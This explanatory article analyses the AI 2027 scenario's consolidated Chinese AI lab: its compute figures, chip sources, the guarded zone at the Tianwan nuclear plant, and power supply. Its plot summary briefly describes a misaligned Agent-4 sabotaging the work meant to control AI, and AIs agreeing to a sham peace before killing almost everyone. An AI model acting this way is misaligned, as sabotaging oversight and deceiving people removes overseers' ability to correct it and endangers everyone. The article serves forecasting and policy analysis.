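# The consolidated Chinese national AI lab in late-2020s AGI scenarios

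## AI 2027 and the ideas needed to follow its China story

*AI 2027* is a forecast in story form. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025. It runs from mid-2025 to about 2030 and covers the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all human intellectual work, and then of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every such task. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, reaches both first. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional and stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese firms with strong AGI projects. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI developers around DeepCent, and the race becomes one between two states as well as between companies.

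### Who wrote it, and what they claim for it

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in mid-2024 and set up the AI Futures Project to write the scenario, as Alexander recounts in *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo is known as a forecaster largely for a 2021 essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", which predicted American limits on chip sales to China, though it dated them to mid-2024 and they came in late 2022. Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster, wrote the first draft of the new scenario in early 2024, and Larsen joined about six months later. Dean, then a Harvard student, produced the computing power and security forecasts that much of the China story depends on. Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

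The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking after each what would happen next. When the group reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. According to the web edition, they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games in which people play governments and companies) and on comments from more than 100 people, dozens of them experts in AI governance or technical work.

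Lifland and his coauthors first wrote the "race" ending, in which OpenBrain presses on despite signs that its AI has goals of its own, and nearly everyone dies in 2030. They wrote the "slowdown" ending later to show how things might go well from roughly the same premises, but they think the race ending is more likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AI safety podcast interview, Lifland said they also tried to write a slowdown lasting longer than two or three months, but gave up because they could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. A close Chinese rival therefore limits how long the slowdown can last, even in the hopeful ending.

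The title *AI 2027* suggests more confidence in that year than its authors had. At publication, 2027 was their modal year for AGI, meaning the single most likely one, but their medians, the dates by which they put the chance at one half, were later. A forecaster who thinks AGI might come soon but might also take decades will have a median well after the mode. Kokotajlo's median for the start of the rapid phase had already slipped to 2028 by launch day, and his co-authors' medians were later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that people read the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

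The authors were also more confident in some parts of the scenario than in others. They tried to write down what they thought most likely on the large matters, which Lifland said included the timeline, government involvement and the AI's misalignment (its having goals its makers did not intend). They then had to fill in details that they knew were individually improbable. Lifland recalled a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% for the specific goals the AI ends up with. The Chinese government's turn to AI is presumably one of the best guesses, while the particular power plant at which it builds is presumably one of the filled-in details.

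A note in the scenario marks another division, at the end of 2026. Up to that point, AI 2027 extrapolates existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After it, AI starts to speed up its own development, and according to the note the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster. The Chinese merger begins in mid-2026, in the better-grounded period. But its date depends on a judgement about when a head of government will change his mind, and the trends listed, none of them political, give little help with that.

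### Chips, weights and AI that speeds up research

"Compute" means computing power, and in practice the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenBrain's new data centres can perform 10²⁸ FLOP in 150 days, 500 times as many.

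Chips are harder to count because they differ so much in speed, so forecasters convert them into H100 equivalents (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A chip with half the speed of an H100 counts as 0.5 H100e. By the end of 2025, OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on 2.5 million H100e, which draw 2 gigawatts of power. For 2.5 million H100s to perform 10²⁸ operations in 150 days, each must average about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. H100e are convenient for comparing countries, but they don't reflect that older or mixed chips are harder to use than the same number of H100e in one modern type.

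Since late 2022 the United States, later with allies, has used export controls to restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In AI 2027, China relies on smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier, and holds about 12% of the world's AI compute. These controls restrict hardware, so they do not stop a Chinese laboratory from reading published research or hiring skilled engineers.

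They also do not stop it from copying a file. A trained model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. OpenBrain's weights take up several terabytes. A thief still needs chips to run the model but does not have to train it, so the weights are worth most to a country short of compute.

The models are worth stealing in 2027 because they have become good at AI research. AI 2027 measures this with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 takes to be about half of all AI progress, with the other half coming from more compute. It accounts for the time experiments take to run as well as the time researchers spend thinking. It is a relative speed, so a higher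 multiplier does not change the limits of what research can achieve. Suppose that human researchers would halve the cost of training a given model every year for five to ten years and then hit a limit. At a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, and research would hit the same limit after 18 to 37 days.

The rapid "takeoff" in the scenario happens because better models speed up research, which produces better models sooner. If each new generation of AI needs twelve months of ordinary research and doubles the multiplier, the first generation takes 12 months, the second six and the third three, and the total stays under 24 months however many follow. This depends on research not getting harder too quickly. If every generation needs more than twice as much research as the one before, each takes longer than the last and there is no explosion. In *AI 2027*, research speeds up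 much faster than it gets harder, and OpenBrain gets from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, made a similar calculation with recent data in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), and found that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, provided the present acceleration compounds.

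The multiplier makes a lag of a few months more serious for China. If two projects start level and only one has a multiplier of 3, after six months that project has made eighteen months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress and the other has made six. A follower could once wait for the leader's ideas to leak out, but now it falls further behind every week unless it obtains the model that is doing the research.

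### The plot in brief

OpenBrain's Agent-1 makes the company's research 50% faster in early 2026 and about twice as fast by the end of the year. Meanwhile, Beijing begins to merge its laboratories. In January 2027 Agent-2, which keeps training on new data every day, triples the pace of research. Soon afterwards China steals its weights and nearly catches up. Agent-3 takes over the coding. Agent-4 is better at research than the human researchers, but it is seriously misaligned, and OpenBrain's staff find signs that it is sabotaging the work meant to keep AI under control. Someone resigns and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of government and company officials votes on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on and robots and factories multiply. The American and Chinese AIs agree to a sham peace that serves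 their own goals, then kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses its few months' lead to build AI more safely, which happens to work, and Washington reaches a similar deal with a Chinese AI that is still misaligned.

### How fast events have moved against the scenario

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a self-assessment, put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that to about 75% in July. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the measures included and the averaging method.

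Their forecasts of what comes next have moved later and then earlier. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had slipped to late 2029. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median earlier, to mid-2028.

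The largest revision came in November, after METR had spent eleven weeks investigating how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's own capability index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, and METR guessed that its share was perhaps 80%. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a chance of under 4% of reaching such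 a speed by November.

All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody slows down on purpose. That assumption may fail, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly asked the industry to slow down.

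The August and November grades don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The August grade averages many indicators. The November grade covers only how much AI speeds up AI research, and it comes from a single company. In August the authors still judged that speedup to be well behind schedule. The evidence is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

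Other forecasters went less far. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, accepted the direction of the change, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The technology writer Ramez Naam rejected the picture altogether. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used data published by OpenAI and Google on real tasks inside their companies to calculate that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He estimated that the scenario overstates the length of such tasks more than a hundredfold. His figures do not refute METR's, since an assistant that handles only short tasks can still speed up a laboratory a good deal if it handles thousands of them. But they are evidence against the next step, in which AI takes over whole research projects. The "five months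 ahead" is therefore a weaker finding than the 70–90%, which rests on more indicators.

### The disputed part

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", seemed "more of a miss". Its members said they were not China experts but would probably have heard by then if Beijing had merged the country's AI projects and given compute heavy priority. Two numbers from the chapter held up better. China's 12% share of world compute still looked reasonable to them, and the gap between the best American and Chinese models came out at about seven months, compared with six in the scenario. Alexander's launch post allows slightly more time for the prediction, since his summary has China waking up around early 2027.

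So far, a late merger would look the same as no merger, and readers of the scenario disagree about which this is. Some doubt that Beijing would want a single project when it has several competing companies within months of the American frontier. Others accept that a merger could happen but question what it would achieve. Pooling chips doesn't add to the national total, so on the scenario's figures even a complete merger could have no more than 12% of the world's compute, and a partial one less. China also might not need a merger to stay in the race. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and may get the weights as well. One well-equipped Chinese company might be able to use them without a merger.

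## How AI 2027 merges China's labs and pools their chips

In *AI 2027*, the merger of China's AI labs begins with an order to share information and takes about a year to produce a single project. Until mid-2026, the unnamed General Secretary of the Communist Party puts his hopes in manufacturing. He distrusts software companies and has avoided a big push on AI, although the state has been trying hard to speed up its chip industry. Party hawks then persuade him that China can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he commits to it fully.

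### From shared ideas to a single project

The first measure, which starts immediately, is a mechanism for AI companies to share information. AI 2027 presents it as the start of nationalisation, so it is presumably compulsory, but gives no details of the order or of what happens to a company that withholds information. At this stage the companies share only ideas, and their data centres are still busy with jobs they started earlier.

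By the end of 2026 the companies also share model weights and divide work among their data centres. One campus might do pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, while another generates synthetic data (training material written by AI) and a third runs research experiments. Meanwhile the best researchers are joining a collective led by DeepCent that shares datasets and computing power, and by about mid-2027 all of them belong to it. They will eventually live and work in the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant with a very large new data centre for DeepCent.

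"Nationalisation" only loosely describes the merger in AI 2027. Some companies have already ordered chips for other purposes and don't want to give the national effort everything they have. AI 2027 leaves open who owns DeepCent after the merger, what the other companies' shareholders receive, and who decides when two teams want the same data centre. These gaps make the forecast harder to check, because an order to exchange ideas without changing ownership would be hard to see from outside.

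Pooling would allow larger training runs. At the start of the merger the collective has about 1.5 million H100e. If it used 40% of this for training runs and got 30% of the chips' rated speed, it could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 150 days, a little over half of what OpenBrain used for Agent-1. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's supplement on chips, uses the same two percentages for the leading American company in 2026. If four companies split the chips evenly, each could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, which is less than OpenBrain used for the older Agent-0. Pooling doesn't change the total amount of computation, but it makes the largest possible training run four times as big. The collective can't get this full benefit in 2026, when each campus does a separate job. It has to wait until enough chips are in one place in the CDZ.

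### The figures for Chinese compute

The table shows China's compute from the year before the merger to the end of 2027, mostly using figures from the scenario's footnotes. Asterisks mark values calculated from AI 2027's figures, with world totals for the months between year-ends estimated from Dean's year-end numbers.

| Date | All of China (H100e) | Share of world | Working for the DeepCent collective | In the CDZ | New chips sent to the CDZ |
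|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 1.5M | about 12%* | no collective yet | no site yet | none |
| Mid-2026 | 3M | 12% | almost 50% (1.5M*) | site just founded | over 80%, rising to over 90% by year-end |
| February 2027 | 5M* | about 11%* | about 70%* (3.5M*) | 40% (2M) | 80% |
| August 2027 | 8.3M* | 10% | 75%* (6.25M*) | 60% (5M) | close to 100% |
| December 2027 | not given | not given | not given | 70% | not given |

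The December value comes from a chart in the AI Futures Project's web edition. The February value for the collective is the least direct in the table. OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute that month, and Dean gives OpenBrain an average of 7 million H100e in the first quarter of 2027, so DeepCent should have about 3.5 million, or 70% of the Chinese total.

The "almost 50%" in mid-2026 is probably the compute that the companies were already spending on advanced AI, counted under the collective's name, rather than pooled compute, since they are then only exchanging ideas and finishing their own jobs. The other half runs services throughout the economy, especially the recommendation systems of internet companies and social networks, and much of it is in clusters too small and scattered to be useful. The CDZ gets only 80% of new chips at first because the rest were already ordered for other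 purposes.

Between mid-2026 and August 2027, the collective's compute grows about 4.2 times, from 1.5 million to 6.25 million H100e. China's total stock grows 2.8 times in that period and the collective's share of it grows 1.5 times, so the merger accounts for the smaller part of the growth. If the collective's share had stayed at one half, it would still have had about 4.2 million H100e by August 2027, although separate companies would have controlled that compute.

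### Where the chips come from

China's stock of AI chips grows from 1.5 million to 3 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in the year to mid-2026. The AI Futures Project attributes the increase to three sources.

| Source | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910C, made in China | 2,000,000 | 800,000 | 0.4 |
| Nvidia GB300, smuggled | 60,000 | 450,000 | 7.5 |
| Nvidia H20, B20 and similar, legally imported | about 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 0.25 |
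| Total* | about 3,060,000 | 1,500,000 | 0.5 |

Huawei provides a little over half of the 1.5 million H100e of new compute, smugglers 30% and legal imports the remaining sixth. The smuggled chips are only 2% of the total number, but they are by far the most powerful. Without them, China would have 2.55 million H100e in mid-2026, or about 10% of the world's compute instead of 12%.

The rate of 7.5 H100e for a GB300 looks high, since Dean rates the B200, an earlier chip in the same line, at 2.5, and even a unit with two such processors would come to only 5. At 5 H100e each, the smuggled chips would add 300,000 H100e. The rate for legal imports looks low, since the average import barely meets Dean's threshold for a chip relevant to AI, which is about a quarter of an H100's performance. Neither point changes the total by much, but together they suggest that 3 million is a round estimate that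 could be off by a few hundred thousand.

### Checking the sums

The February 2027 figures are slightly inconsistent. If 2 million H100e is 40% of China's compute, the national total is 5 million, up 2 million from mid-2026. Sending 80–90% of the new chips to the CDZ would give it 1.6–1.8 million H100e, or 32–36% of the total. To reach 2 million, China would have to send every new chip there or also move in 200,000–400,000 H100e of older chips.

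A footnote suggests how the AI Futures Project calculated that the CDZ has 40% of China's compute. In the scenario, China has been sending 80% of its new chips there, and its total compute has doubled since early 2026. Half of the compute is therefore new, and 80% of that half is 40% of the total. But chips only began going to the CDZ in mid-2026, so the calculation apparently includes chips that arrived in the first half of the year, before the site existed.

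The error is too small to affect the plot, and it mostly disappears by August. By then the CDZ has 5 million H100e, or 60% of China's total, so China has about 8.3 million, 3.3 million more than in February. If the CDZ had 2 million in February, it has received 90% of the new chips. If it had only 1.6–1.8 million, it has received nearly all of them, which better fits AI 2027's statement that China was by then sending close to 100% of new chips there. AI 2027 is less consistent about the earlier rate. In the mid-2026 chapter, the rate passes 90% by the end of that year, but a note to the August 2027 chapter gives it as 80% in late 2026.

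AI 2027 has a larger discrepancy in how much of China's compute DeepCent controls. In the August chapter, "almost all" of it works for DeepCent, but the footnote's figures add up to 75%, with 60% in the CDZ and 15% that DeepCent uses elsewhere for less important work. The rest is at sites without strong security, which China leaves out because it fears American cyberattacks. Since China has 10% of the world's compute, DeepCent's 75% share is about 7.5% of the world total, against OpenBrain's 20%, which gives OpenBrain an advantage of about 2.7 to 1. Elsewhere, the same chapter gives DeepCent the full 10%, which reduces the advantage to 2 to 1.

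OpenBrain's 20% is uncertain. It matches Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, but his forecast for July to September averages 12 million H100e, only 1.9 times DeepCent's 6.25 million. A ratio of about 2 also fits the scenario's statement that DeepCent's research proceeds at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute.

Dean gives OpenBrain an average of 4 million H100e in 2026, 2.7 times the new collective's 1.5 million. After a year of merging, DeepCent has either reduced that ratio to about 2 or not reduced it at all, depending on which figure for OpenBrain one uses. China's merger mostly just keeps pace because compute is becoming concentrated in the United States too. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from about 9% while it trains Agent-1 to 16% while it trains Agent-3, and it achieves this without a merger, by raising money and renting data centres.

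### Where the authors' texts differ

The scenario and its supplement give different values for China's share of world compute. Dean estimates 14% for late 2024 and about 13% for 2027, though his summary gives a roughly constant 12%. The scenario gives 12% for mid-2026 and 10% for August 2027. Different dates explain some of the variation, but the two values for 2027 are hard to reconcile. Dean expects the world to have 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, so a difference of three percentage points is 3 million H100e, as much as all of China has in mid-2026.

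To estimate China's share of world compute in 2024, Dean starts with the 9% owned by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. He adds half of the 9% owned outside both China and the United States, because much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore, and he thinks Chinese companies probably use it or smuggle it home. This makes 13.5%, which he rounds to 14%. For 2027, he expects the four companies to own 8% and owners outside both countries to own 5%. The same method would give 10.5%, close to the scenario's 10%. To get 13%, he would have to count all of that 5% as Chinese, or add chips smuggled to other Chinese organisations, which he says make the national total significantly higher than what the four companies own.

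His other shares have errors of a similar size. For example, he has xAI using 12% of the world's compute in 2027, even though it owns 9% and uses only its own chips. He calls this part of the forecast "uncertain but informed" and says that public information is limited. A difference of two or three percentage points between the authors' figures therefore probably doesn't reflect a disagreement about China.

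The definition of "Chinese compute" matters more for the merger. About a third of Dean's 14% belongs to foreign owners, and much of it is abroad. The scenario places its 3 million H100e in China. A Chinese company can rent a data centre in Malaysia, but Beijing can't order the data centre's owner to join a national project, and the chips can't go in the CDZ unless someone brings them into China. If a third of the 3 million were abroad, the state could pool about 2 million H100e.

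The texts also differ on how much of its compute China was using to develop AGI before the merger. In one passage, Dean says it was 20% of China's compute in late 2024, or 3% of world compute. In another, he says it was 40%, or 2% of world compute. Only the first pair of figures fits China's 14% share of world compute, since 20% of that share is 2.8% of the world total and 40% is 5.6%. Dean expects China to dedicate 90% of its compute to AGI by the end of 2027, or about 12% of world compute. That would be four times the starting figure if it was 3%, but only about double if it was 5.6%.

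Dean assumes a unified national effort and then works out how much compute it would have, so his forecast is not evidence that the merger will happen. He does not derive the 90% from anything about China, and he also expects Google to go from about 30% to 90% and Meta from about 30% to 80%, without government direction. A Chinese shift towards AGI might therefore happen without a merger. The forecast for China is distinctive because all of this compute goes to one project.

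China is also a stronger competitor in Dean's supplement than in the story. In the supplement, China uses 12% of the world's compute for AGI at the end of 2027 and the leading American company uses 20%, an advantage of about 1.7 to 1. The scenario's August figures put the advantage at 2.7 to 1. Four months of growth can't explain much of the difference, because by December the CDZ holds 70% of China's compute and, in the slowdown ending, DeepCent operates entirely inside it. DeepCent therefore has at most 70% of China's compute, well short of the 90% in the supplement.

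The start date is also uncertain, because Alexander gives it as early 2027 in his launch summary on Astral Codex Ten. The summary is a single paragraph, and he may have conflated the merger with the theft of Agent-2's weights. If China only began sending chips to the CDZ in February 2027, at the same 80–90% rate, the site would have 2.7–3 million H100e by August, or 32–36% of the national total instead of 60%. It would also have almost no chips when the United States retaliates for the theft with cyberattacks. In the scenario, those attacks fail to do serious damage because 40% of China's compute is already behind the site's defences.

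### Mixed hardware, and how Agent-2 fixes it

Counting in H100e overstates the strength of a merged Chinese project, which inherits chips of several makes and generations. The AI Futures Project explains in a note to the February 2027 chapter that China needs more chips for the same processing power, and that different kinds don't always connect efficiently, which strains the network between them. In the year to mid-2026, China needs about 3 million chips to get 1.5 million H100e, whereas an American company would need 600,000 B200s, at 2.5 H100e each.

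DeepCent also has software problems. Non-Nvidia chips lack CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and differences between chips make the training code more complicated, slower and more likely to fail. DeepCent is also behind the American companies in loading data, scheduling jobs and splitting a model among many chips, so more of its hardware sits idle.

AI 2027 calls the overall compute disadvantage "marginal but important" without specifying how much of it comes from mixing chips. The effect of mixing could be substantial. Dean assumes that the leading American company gets 30% of its chips' rated speed. If DeepCent got only 20%, its 2 million H100e in the CDZ would do the work of about 1.3 million at 30%.

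In the story this doesn't last, because China steals Agent-2 in the same month, February 2027. AI 2027 argues that most of these problems need only effort and testing, so they suit an AI that is almost as good as the best human research engineers. Within about a month, the Chinese project is keeping its chips running and using them nearly as well as the Americans do.

AI 2027 gives no calculation for the month, so it is best read as a guess. The merger's value also depends on the theft of Agent-2. Without it, DeepCent's human engineers would have to do the same work, and the pooled chips would take longer to become as useful as their H100e count implies. Even with the stolen model, DeepCent still has too little compute. In August, AI speeds up DeepCent's research tenfold and OpenBrain's 25-fold, a difference the scenario attributes mainly to compute.

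### When the United States merges its companies too

AI 2027 describes centralisation as China's only advantage by August 2027. DeepCent uses 75% of China's compute. American companies together have 70% of the world's compute, but OpenBrain has only 20% of the world's compute, less than a third of the American total.

In the slowdown ending, Washington removes this advantage in about a month. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to close the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their compute. AI 2027 explains this merger in more detail than the Chinese one. The companies' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, and in return they and much of their staff get places in a new organisation. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to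 50%. Another 20% of world compute is also in the United States but stays outside OpenBrain because it is in small clusters, runs critical services or is too hard to secure, much like the part of China's compute that DeepCent never gets. OpenBrain then holds 71% of American compute, close to DeepCent's 75% of Chinese compute.

AI 2027 describes the result as a fivefold American advantage, which again counts all of China's 10% as DeepCent's. If DeepCent had 7.5%, the advantage would be nearly sevenfold. Once both countries have merged their companies, the ratio between the two projects is roughly the ratio between their national chip stocks, and China can't improve it by merging further.

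## The guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant

*AI 2027* puts the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at Tianwan, on the Yellow Sea coast of Jiangsu province. Besides DeepCent's data centre, the zone has guarded housing and offices for the researchers who will move there. By February 2027 the state has airgapped the site, closing its external connections, and divided it into compartments so that people in one part can't reach the work in another. The AI Futures Project gives little other detail about the zone, and doesn't state its headcount, its cost or when the researchers will move.

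### What each feature is for

The plant supplies power. The zone's other features prevent problems that OpenBrain, the American company, faces without them. OpenBrain's campuses are spread across the United States and exchange model weights over fast fibre links. After the theft of Agent-2, the company can't close those links without stalling its training runs, so it only monitors and encrypts them more heavily. At a single site, that traffic stays inside the fence, and the operators can close every other connection.

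Closing connections makes the weights harder to steal because the file is so large. When OpenBrain later shuts many of its high-bandwidth links, a thief would need more than three months to copy the roughly 10 terabytes of Agent-3, at about 1.3 megabytes per second. That gives the defenders a long time to notice.

Many algorithmic ideas are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and OpenBrain's staff go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. The housing protects these ideas because researchers who live in a compound have fewer such conversations. The compartments limit how much any one spy or piece of malicious software can reach.

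Airgapping also protects against sabotage, such as the American cyberattacks of February 2027, but not completely. Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers generally attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010 even though the plant's control systems were offline. Someone probably carried it in on a USB drive. An airgapped data centre also can't serve customers over the internet or easily share a training run with another campus, so it suits training and research, and DeepCent keeps some lower-stakes work outside.

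### Is Tianwan big enough?

The scenario calls Tianwan the largest nuclear power plant in the world, but it was not the largest by capacity in April 2025, when the scenario appeared, or in mid-2026, when the fictional zone opens. The table gives gross capacity, which includes the electricity the reactors use themselves.

| Units | Design | Gross capacity of each | Running total | Status in December 2026 |
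|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | VVER-1000 (Russian) | 1,060 MW | 2,120 MW | operating since 2007 |
| 3 and 4 | VVER-1000 (Russian) | 1,126 MW | 4,372 MW | operating since 2018 |
| 5 and 6 | ACPR-1000 (Chinese) | 1,118 MW | 6,608 MW | operating since 2020 and 2021 |
| 7 | VVER-1200 (Russian) | 1,265 MW | 7,873 MW | newly in commercial operation |
| 8 | VVER-1200 (Russian) | 1,265 MW | 9,138 MW | due in 2027 |

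The capacities come from Global Energy Monitor's *Tianwan nuclear power plant* for the two oldest units, from World Nuclear Association's *Tianwan 3*, *Tianwan 5* and *Tianwan 6*, and from Enerdata's *1.2 GW Tianwan-7 nuclear reactor enters commissioning stage (China)* for the newest design. The capacity given for unit 4 is that of its twin, unit 3.

Antena 3's *Cea mai mare centrală nucleară din lume are 8 reactoare* names Japan's 8.2 GW Kashiwazaki-Kariwa as the plant that Tianwan will overtake. South Korea's Hanul plant, which also has eight reactors, is similar in size. Tianwan's Unit 7 entered commercial operation at the start of December 2026, according to Interfax's *В Китае ввели в эксплуатацию энергоблок №7 АЭС "Тяньвань"* (2026), but Tianwan is still about 0.3 GW smaller than the Japanese plant. Unit 8, which should start up in the first quarter of 2027, will make it larger. The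 claim is therefore early by about a year, though Kashiwazaki-Kariwa has been idle for most of the time since the 2011 Fukushima accident, and Tianwan has long produced more electricity.

The plant can supply the zone, which is all that matters for the plot. The CDZ draws 2 GW in February 2027, about a quarter of the capacity of the first seven units. In August it draws 4 GW, which is 44% of the capacity of all eight, or 51% if unit 8 is late. At 4 GW, the zone would use 35 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, about half of the complete plant's expected output, which Global Times' *Tianwan nuclear power plant Unit 7 in China-Russia cooperation project* puts at more than 70 billion kWh a year.

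Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 MW. The CDZ is more than twice as large five months later and more than four times as large by August 2027. The Star's *AI integration plan for China energy sector* (2026) reports that all of China's computing centres used 170 billion kWh in 2025, so a 4 GW zone alone would add a fifth to that total.

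One real Chinese project comes close to the February figure. Jinko Power, a solar plant developer, announced a computing centre with 1 GW of IT load (power for the computers alone, excluding cooling) at Zhongwei in the north-western region of Ningxia, according to Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026). The $3.6 billion budget can't cover many chips, since filling 1 GW at 1 kW per H100e would cost about $20 billion at Dean's 2026 cost of $20,000 each.

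The speed of construction is harder to believe than the size. In the scenario, the zone opens with enough power for the world's largest single-site cluster and lacks only the chips, which are at least a year away. The power station did exist in mid-2026, but a data centre also needs substations, cooling and buildings, and the scenario doesn't explain who built them before the General Secretary had decided on a national project.

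### Power per chip

The CDZ has 2 million H100e drawing 1 kW each in February and 5 million drawing 0.8 kW each in August, including cooling and other overheads. Dean's world averages per H100e are 0.7 kW at the end of 2026 and 0.55 kW at the end of 2027. In February the zone therefore needs 43% more power than the 2026 average for the same computation. August falls between Dean's two dates, so the zone then needs between 14% and 45% more power than the world average.

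A penalty of this kind makes sense, because older chips do less work per watt. Dean's world average for 2024 was 1 kW per H100e, the same as the zone's in February 2027. The August figure is harder to explain, because the zone gains 3 million H100e from February to August but only 2 GW. The new chips therefore draw about 0.67 kW per H100e, close to the world average for new data centres. Smuggled Nvidia chips could be that efficient, but domestic chips three years behind the frontier probably couldn't. If the additions needed 1 kW per H100e, the zone would draw 5 GW in August. Tianwan could still supply that, so inefficient chips would mostly cost China more for electricity and cooling equipment.

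### What Jiangsu would lose

Interfax reports that unit 7 sells its electricity to the national grid at a fixed price set by the authorities. A zone that drew 4 GW would take power from existing customers. Units 7 and 8 can together deliver about 2.3 GW after powering their own equipment, so even if the zone got all of it, it would need another 1.7 GW from the older reactors, or nearly 15 billion kWh a year.

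Jiangsu, one of China's most industrial provinces, could absorb the loss of 4 GW, which is less than 3% of its summer peak demand of around 150 GW. The loss would matter most on the hottest days, when the province has little spare capacity and would have to burn more coal or import more power. The zone would still need the grid, because every reactor has to shut down periodically for refuelling.

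The province also has some say in this. World Nuclear News' *Key commissioning tests completed at Tianwan 7* reports that Jiangsu Guoxin Group, a provincial state company, owns 20% of the company that runs the plant. A General Secretary fully committed to AI could overrule the province, but the scenario leaves out a negotiation that would probably take some months.

### Nuclear data centres are an idea, and western ones are policy

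Chinese nuclear companies would like to sell power to AI companies. Ma and Yang (2025), in *核能与算力中心低碳协同发展模式初探*, discuss doing this through ordinary power trading or direct off-grid supply, and list obstacles in policy, regulation, technology, cost and the market. Ma and Yang both work for subsidiaries of China's state nuclear industry. In January 2026 Alibaba set up a joint venture with China National Nuclear Power, the listed company that Global Energy Monitor lists as Tianwan's owner. According to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Teams With China's Nuclear Leader to Power AI Expansion* (2026), the registration papers mention energy generation but don't specify what the venture will do. The venture's capital is $36 million, about 1% of the budget for the Zhongwei project.

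In March the chairman of China National Nuclear Power, Lu Tiezhong, urged a national advisory body to make nuclear power the backbone of AI's electricity supply. *Nuclear power eyed as backbone for surging energy needs of smart tech* (Zheng, 2026) reports that he also praised a 2 GW solar project on the tidal flats at Tianwan, but mentions no data centre there. Two months later, four national agencies took up part of the idea in an action plan that tells officials to "explore" supplying computing facilities directly from nuclear power, hydrogen and other sources (Wang, 2026, *人工智能与能源加速“双向奔赴”*). In Chinese planning documents, "explore" usually appears before any specific project or budget has been set.

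China Policy's *the AI+ energy action plan* also describes pilots closer to the CDZ, which pair AI facilities of around 1 GW with dedicated energy systems. But the plan expects work that can be moved to go towards wind and solar power, with separate measures for facilities that have to stay in the east. Training runs are among the easiest jobs to move because no customer is waiting for an instant reply.

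Beijing has pushed computing westward since early 2022 under its "Eastern Data, Western Compute" programme. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) finds the largest clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia and expects more in Qinghai and Xinjiang. These regions have more wind and solar power than their grids can use, and data centres can buy the surplus. The clusters near Shanghai and in Guangdong are smaller. Even in Lianyungang, the city where Tianwan is located, the next nuclear plant has a different purpose. World Nuclear News' *China starts construction of innovative nuclear project* reports that the plant's three reactors will supply industrial heat as well as electricity.

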